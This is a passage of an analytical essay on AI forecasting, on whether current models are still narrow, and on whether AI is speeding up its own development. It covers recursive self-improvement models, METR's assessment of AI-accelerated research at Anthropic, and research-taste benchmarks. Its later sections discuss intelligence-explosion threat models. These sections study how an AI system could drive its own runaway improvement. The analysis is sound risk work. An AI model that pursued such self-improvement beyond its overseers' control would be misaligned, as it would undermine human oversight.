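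The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, although superforecasters had put the odds against this at more than 40 to 1.

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, and these four results aren't independent, since better language models would raise all the scores at once. Still, every error was in the same direction. The specialists did better on AI, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%, but they also thought each result less likely than not.

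The same people expected too much of climate technology, so they evidently weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists said 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

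Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with any particular view of the long-term risks. A good record over three years is therefore little help in deciding whose forecast for 2045 to trust.

Forecasts of more advanced AI have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the large survey of AI researchers. Between the two rounds, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

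ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, so the researchers had good reason to change their minds, but a forecast that moves by 13 years in one year can't have been very secure. The 69-year gap between the two milestones is also hard to explain, even allowing for the time companies would need to replace workers once machines could do every job. Sarma and colleagues warn that there are still too few settled forecasts to show which methods work.

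### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has overestimated some developments and underestimated others. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantities they could measure. For example, they had expected the best score on a test of fixing software bugs to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. In July, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

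Forecasters at the AI Futures Project repeatedly revised their forecasts during 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

Three months later they changed much more. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

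All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

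Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

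This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents the recent changes as largely a response to the METR report, and several people reacting to one report don't provide independent evidence. Patel's view has a partly separate basis, since a major reason for it was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

Some well-informed people still expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel hosted in late November. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

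We will soon have some evidence about who is right, but perhaps not enough to settle the matter. Suppose that Lifland and colleagues give 50%, the middle of their range, to expert-beating AI before 2028. Erdil's probability for that earlier date can be no more than about 20%. The result will favour Lifland and colleagues by at least 2.5 to 1 if such AI arrives before 2028, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. A reader who strongly favoured one side beforehand could reasonably still favour it after either result.

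### Opposite errors for AI and for brains

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a lot of money and hard work, from progress that needs new insights. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well but insight hardly at all. They considered brain emulation one of the few routes to AI for which there was a convincing case that grind would be enough. On this view, predicted dates for emulation should have been more reliable than predicted dates for AI.

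Markram's project had money and a plan but fell far short of its goal, while AI passed the benchmarks in the 2022 forecasting tournament sooner than most participants expected. One explanation is that laborious work goes faster in some fields than in others. AI developers could improve their systems by buying more chips and training larger models, whereas neuroscientists have to prepare and measure living or preserved tissue, which is slow physical work. Kurzweil's wrong forecasts about hardware and biology fit the same pattern, as do the tournament participants' wrong forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture.

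However, there is less evidence of a consistent error in forecasts of emulation than in forecasts of AI. Nobody seems to have collected emulation forecasts like the 95 for AI, and Markram's is the most famous partly because it failed so publicly. Kurzweil's date for uploading, the 2030s, hasn't arrived. For decades AI forecasters predicted dates that were too early, before some of them began predicting dates that were too late, so a long run of missed dates for emulation would not show that the next one must be wrong.

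## Are present AI systems still narrow?

We can check the first link in the chain, that present AI becomes general, by looking at existing systems instead of relying on forecasts. By late 2026 the leading models are no longer narrow in the ordinary sense, since a single model can write software, prove theorems and fill in tax forms. But they are still unreliable at some things people find easy, and nearly all the evidence of their abilities comes from tasks done on a screen.

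### Why sceptics thought the successes wouldn't add up

For most of AI's history, sceptics had good reason to doubt that a new success meant thinking machines were near. Each success came from a separate system, built for one task by people who understood that task. A chess program and a postcode reader don't combine into something that can run a shop, and adding a hundred more such programs wouldn't help.

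The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that the earliest programs put researchers on a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. He took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and Mitchell (2021) quotes his definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but it can't take it beyond the top of the tree.

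Dreyfus thought that AI's methods would fail at common sense. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston (*Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*), he used a children's story in which Janet plans to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, but a program needs some way to work this out. A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

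Some AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's criticism. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of declaring impossible what a beginner could program.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained that people overestimate AI because they assume a machine that can do a task also has the related knowledge a person would have. If a person tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling systems of the time could label the photograph correctly but had none of this knowledge.

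The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden was more sympathetic to AI, which she valued as a way of studying the mind. But in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), she described general intelligence as the field's "holy grail" and was sceptical about the singularity. In a 2018 essay for *Aeon*, she argued that computers lack needs, so nothing matters to them. This objection is separate from narrowness, because it would apply even to a machine that could do everything.

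Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, drew the sceptical case together as four fallacies:

1. Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. This is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Moravec, among others, had pointed out that the reverse is often true, and that adult-level draughts is easier to program than a one-year-old's perception and movement.
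3. Words such as "learn" and "understand" describe what programs do. Researchers who name a program or a test after a human ability may convince themselves that it has, or measures, that ability.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence that thought depends on the body and emotions, and describes mind uploading as an extreme consequence of believing otherwise.

### A fair description of its targets

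The objection was true of Deep Blue. Its engineers built chess knowledge into the program and its chips, and none of that knowledge would have helped it play draughts, let alone hold a conversation.

Image classifiers were harder to call narrow because they learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. But a classifier of the 2010s could only choose from a fixed list of labels. ImageNet, the collection of photographs that researchers used to compare these systems, took its labels from an existing dictionary-like database. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, repeats the criticism that ImageNet was therefore a very specific test of vision, though people treated it as general.

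Classifiers were also brittle. Mitchell describes how they learned shortcuts, which were statistical patterns that gave the right answer for the wrong reason and failed on unfamiliar pictures. Changes to an image that no person would notice could also make a classifier fail.

AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, which sets out to debunk the belief in its title, draws the popular conclusion that "we only have narrow AI". It quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who described the systems of the time as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. Chollet later designed the best-known test of whether AI had overcome this limitation.

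### One model, many tasks

Developers now build a general model in two main stages. In pre-training, a large neural network learns to predict text, and often images, from a huge and varied collection. It learns languages, facts, programming and styles of argument together, because all of them help with prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. This stage teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and to act as an agent, using tools and checking the result of each step before taking the next.

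*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, presents one system for software engineering, cybersecurity, science, web browsing and office work, rather than a separate program for each. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the set of mathematical problems that Clark also cited.

Such models also pass the older sceptics' tests, answering Brooks's questions about Frisbees and Dreyfus's question about the kite. The kite story alone is weak evidence because it has been in print for decades and may have been in the training data, but models also handle new stories of the same kind. Programmers never found a way to write down all the exceptions about marbles and cookies, and pre-training made it unnecessary to do so.

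This weakens the first-step argument, because when one training method produces all the successes, each is some evidence of how far that method can go. When each success needed its own program, a long list of them mainly showed how much engineering had been done. The method might still have a limit, like the height of the monkey's tree, but that limit is at least high enough to include research mathematics.

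A sceptic could answer that the model is a large bundle of narrow skills, one for each kind of problem in its training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation Chollet co-founded, took roughly this position. It argued that AI could automate work only where a model had seen enough of the subject in training and software could check its answers exactly. Human reasoning has no such limits, so the foundation concluded that models "remain bound to task-specific training".

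What counts as "general" therefore depends on what we measure. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends measuring performance across a broad range of tasks, and by that standard today's models are clearly general. Chollet's foundation instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model with a thousand memorised skills would not meet that definition.

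### Learning an unfamiliar game

The foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 test to measure this kind of learning. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls but no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept many of the games private so that developers couldn't train on them.

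About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. Most games take a person only a few minutes. In March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%.

OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Sol did badly partly because the standard test setup did not let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could retain that reasoning and condense long histories.

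GPT-6 Astra then did much better on either setup. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
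| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026) stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score needed a special setup. This setup seems fairer for comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. But ARC Prize has a good reason to keep both setups, since it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

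The scores reflect efficiency as well as success. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and acknowledges that this was wrong. People were still far cheaper. The best run cost about $19,000, while the human players received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

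OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The foundation had found signs of this problem with its earlier puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly without being told it. New private games make memorisation harder, but a model could still have been trained on the general format.

The foundation's 2026 competition, which required entrants to run their systems on limited hardware with no internet access, provides some independent evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a freely available model that scored about 76% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The developers did not train the entry on the test games. It learned each game by trying short sequences of moves and recording confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in its own files.

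These results refute the strongest version of the foundation's spring argument, since models can now work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience. ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not consider it AGI, because the games are small, predictable worlds with a definite way to win.

Gary Marcus takes a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive. He also feels vindicated, because Astra solved the games by writing compact symbolic descriptions of how they worked, which he had long argued AI would need. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He adds that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI, despite the test's name. Assuming that it does is essentially Mitchell's third fallacy.

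### Proofs, programs and ordinary office work

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can go beyond their training data. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, almost certainly no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof contained a completely new construction. In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

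No system could have retrieved these proofs from its training set, because they did not yet exist. But they come from a field where software can check every step, so they are consistent with the narrower claim that AI does best where it can get exact feedback.

Software is another such field, though a less perfect example. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Like people, they benefit from being able to run a program, see that it fails and try again.

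Results are weaker where success is harder to check. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software, taking around 40 minutes on each. This was an improvement on the previous model, which scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long. But a person who could solve 98% of a set of research-level mathematics problems would probably not fail more than a quarter of these tasks.

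### Failing at easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied this unevenness in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote questions that people find straightforward, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, and grouped them into 136 families of four closely related versions. They then gave 18 models six attempts at every question. Sixteen of those models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions.

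The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, the probability that a model gets an entire family right when it answers each of the four versions four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 74%.

Much of the drop comes from requiring sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model were right 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, and its errors fell at random, it would meet that requirement only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Astra's actual figure was much higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

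The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People answered the original version of each question correctly 91% of the time, below the best models' score on a single try, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three out of four people could answer. The researchers did not ask anyone to answer sixteen times. They also chose the questions to trip up models, so the results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

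Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Most often, a model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures. Giving models longer to think helped far less with visual questions than with mathematics. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and only 3 in vision.

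*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy. Mitchell's second fallacy therefore still describes a real gap, although it is much smaller than it was. In 2021, examples of what AI couldn't do included holding a conversation. The remaining failures are more like miscounting keys because some overlap.

Models also sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked. About 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from accepting a false premise or giving the usual solution to a well-known riddle in which the researchers had changed a crucial detail. This resembles the shortcut learning that Mitchell described in image classifiers.

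Mitchell has continued to look for such shortcuts. She co-wrote *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on simple grid puzzles. The best models matched people's accuracy when given the puzzles as text, but the rules they gave for their answers relied on superficial features more often than people's did. The study predates the models of 2026, so this finding may not apply to them.

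Small error rates matter most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. In programming, tests catch many mistakes, but an agent that misreads a chart halfway through a report may get no such warning. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

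### Months of experience and physical work

A new employee usually gets better at a job over several months, but a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave this as a major reason for expecting AI to take a long time to transform the economy, since a worker who can't build up experience is hard to rely on.

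Models do have a partial substitute. An agent can keep notes and reread them, as Frieder's entry did with the rules of each game. The notes last after the model has run out of room for the original conversation. This counts as learning on the job, but the competition allowed only nine hours for all the games together. An employee learns over years which customers need careful handling, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down. Success in short games is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't establish that notes are enough.

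The evidence about physical work is less direct. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based because its designers wanted to test reasoning instead of reflexes, and *Humanity's First Exam* uses still images and text. A model could get full marks on both without being able to pick up a coffee mug.

Mitchell's example of overconfidence about physical tasks was the self-driving car, which several companies had promised for 2020. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. This success came years late and from a system built specifically for driving, so it fits the old view of AI as a series of separate achievements better than GPT-6 Astra does.

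Brooks remains sceptical about robots meant to do any manual job. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training humanoid robots mainly on video, whereas human hands depend on a very rich sense of touch. Pre-training worked for language because people had already written an enormous amount of text, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel. Developers could overcome this obstacle by collecting the data or finding a method that needs less, though AI's success at office work is no reason to think they already have.

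### What remains of the objection

The leading AI models are no longer separate programs, each confined to its own task. Their new proofs and their performance in unfamiliar games are hard to reconcile with the claim that they only repeat what they saw in training. Dreyfus's warning about inference still applies, though to a smaller gap, because success where the rules are fixed and answers are easy to check does not establish equal ability in open-ended work, in perception or in a workshop. A reasonable person could say that AGI has arrived if the standard is matching people across most intellectual tasks, but it has not arrived by ARC Prize's standard, which covers any skill a human can acquire.

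Whether present AI systems are narrow does not settle whether a singularity will happen, because an intelligence explosion depends on machines improving AI faster than further improvements become harder to find, rather than on generality. People have general intelligence, and thousands of them have worked on AI for seventy years without causing an explosion. A system that excelled only at AI research could in principle start one, while a system that could do every office job as well as an average employee might not.

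Uploading depends even less on whether AI is general. A model can learn to reason from text, but only measurements of a particular person's brain can show how that person's neurons are connected. The success of models without bodies counts against the strongest form of Mitchell's argument about the fourth fallacy, since a great deal of intellectual work evidently doesn't require a body. But a machine's ability to prove theorems without a body doesn't show that a human mind could function without one.

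## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI already helps its developers improve AI faster. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. An intelligence explosion would also require progress to keep accelerating even if nobody added people or chips, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Where Good's argument can fail

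We can write Good's 1965 argument as four premises:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better one than people can.
3. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
4. The improvements are large enough, and arrive quickly enough, to add up to an explosion.

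Good did not state the fourth premise separately. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion may not follow. As with Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the process dies out if the improvements shrink quickly enough.

The third premise can also fail. Hutter lists several obstacles that Chalmers identified, including a ceiling on intelligence and a "local maximum", meaning a design that no small change can improve even though a very different design would be better. Walsh's objection also applies, since a machine might be excellent at most tasks without being good at designing machines.

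A machine can speed up AI research before it surpasses people at everything, and while people still direct the work, so Good's argument also assumes more than it needs to. We can therefore look for the beginnings of the loop in today's companies. Cunningham and colleagues call the crucial condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

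### A model of the loop

Economists and forecasters often reduce the fourth premise to one number, the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software is more efficient if it needs less computing to reach the same level of ability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

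Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done each month. The next doubling of efficiency will be harder, though, and will take 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Its length, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

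2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.71 times the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work but the same amount of time, so growth is exponential.

The table shows how many months software takes to reach various multiples of its starting efficiency if the first doubling takes 12 months.

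| r | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 | 84 | 180 | never |
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | never |
| 1.2 | 12 | 23 | 32 | 41 | 110 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 41 |

When r is 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Some writers have fitted this kind of hyperbolic growth to world population.

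No real process would get that far. The model soon requires software to double in efficiency within days, while a large training run takes months. Every task also requires some minimum amount of computing, and r should fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. Once r drops below 1, progress slows again. The model is more useful for asking whether growth would accelerate for a while and how long that might last. Even ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient.

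Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number raises monthly progress by only 41%, the 41 months become about 75. The threshold is still 1, because economists define r to allow for this duplication.

A large speed-up doesn't prove that r is above 1. If a company suddenly gained ten times as many researchers, it would make faster progress at first whatever the value of r. With r at 0.5, the extra speed would then fade as the remaining problems became harder.

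### Estimates of r

Researchers can't observe r directly because no company has fully automated AI research. They estimate it by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in software efficiency.

In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found that returns to software research might be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but the evidence was inconclusive. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their study as the most detailed of its kind then available. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill later obtained central estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed that software would eventually approach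 a limit. They estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would fit more than ten years of progress into one.

These figures make acceleration plausible, but they come from a period when AI companies were both hiring more people and buying more chips. That makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better thinking and how much from running more experiments. If the experiments mattered most, extra AI researchers would achieve less than the estimates imply.

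Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if Ho and Whitfill's values held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. On the simple model above, the first doubling would have to take about two months if r is 1.2, or nearly six months if r is 1.9. That seems possible, because Chan and colleagues expect that one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers by then. Their co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who know the technology well but work for companies that are trying to automate this research.

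Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI now helps to produce the next one, without assuming full automation. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold. However, they call the estimate rough and think the effect has been growing.

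### METR's visit to Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

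The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

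When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased internal models. With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that there had been one sudden jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

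METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

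Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who had seen all of it might not be certain.

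### What Anthropic says

In a public report in August, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI that was substantial but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

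The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. The statement is good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it doesn't confirm that current models have doubled the pace of its research.

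Other figures from Anthropic measure how much work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But a company can automate a lot of work without speeding up its research as much. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding will only double the researcher's output. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's coding figures.

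Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on one, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions, and earlier research showing that people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. The November assessment is more persuasive because it is based on the models the research produced. Even this kind of evidence may become harder to collect, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

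### Which experiment should come next?

Research requires both programming and judgement about what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each attempt, a "researcher" designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The researchers were 20 AI models and 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies and universities. All of them used the same coding agent and had up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip.

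Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human attempt on each task. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours would have a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $280 each, while the human attempts cost about $9,100 each, mainly because of the experts' salaries.

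The multiplier of the leading models, which reflects how quickly they reach good results, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Measured against the human experts, the scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the submissions with existing research. Most applied or combined known methods, some significantly changed a method, and none contained an invented component. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts found no inventions either. The human experts did not invent anything, so this shows only that models can do well on these tasks without new ideas. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that AI can produce new ideas.

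The best human researchers were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from random variation. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

TasteVal's tasks give researchers a reliable score quickly, which most research does not. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks in which the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with only four tasks this could have been chance. The experts did not attempt the messy versions, and might have done worse on them too.

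The tests also began with a problem that someone else had chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

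Even so, better experimental judgement could strengthen the loop considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out experimental judgement. If AI directed every experiment and the recent trend applied to research at leading companies, progress would keep accelerating on its own for most plausible values of the model's main parameter. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, this would happen only for the upper half of those values, and not at all if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

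### Is there enough computing power?

AI companies use a lot of computing power to test ideas, so a million AI researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

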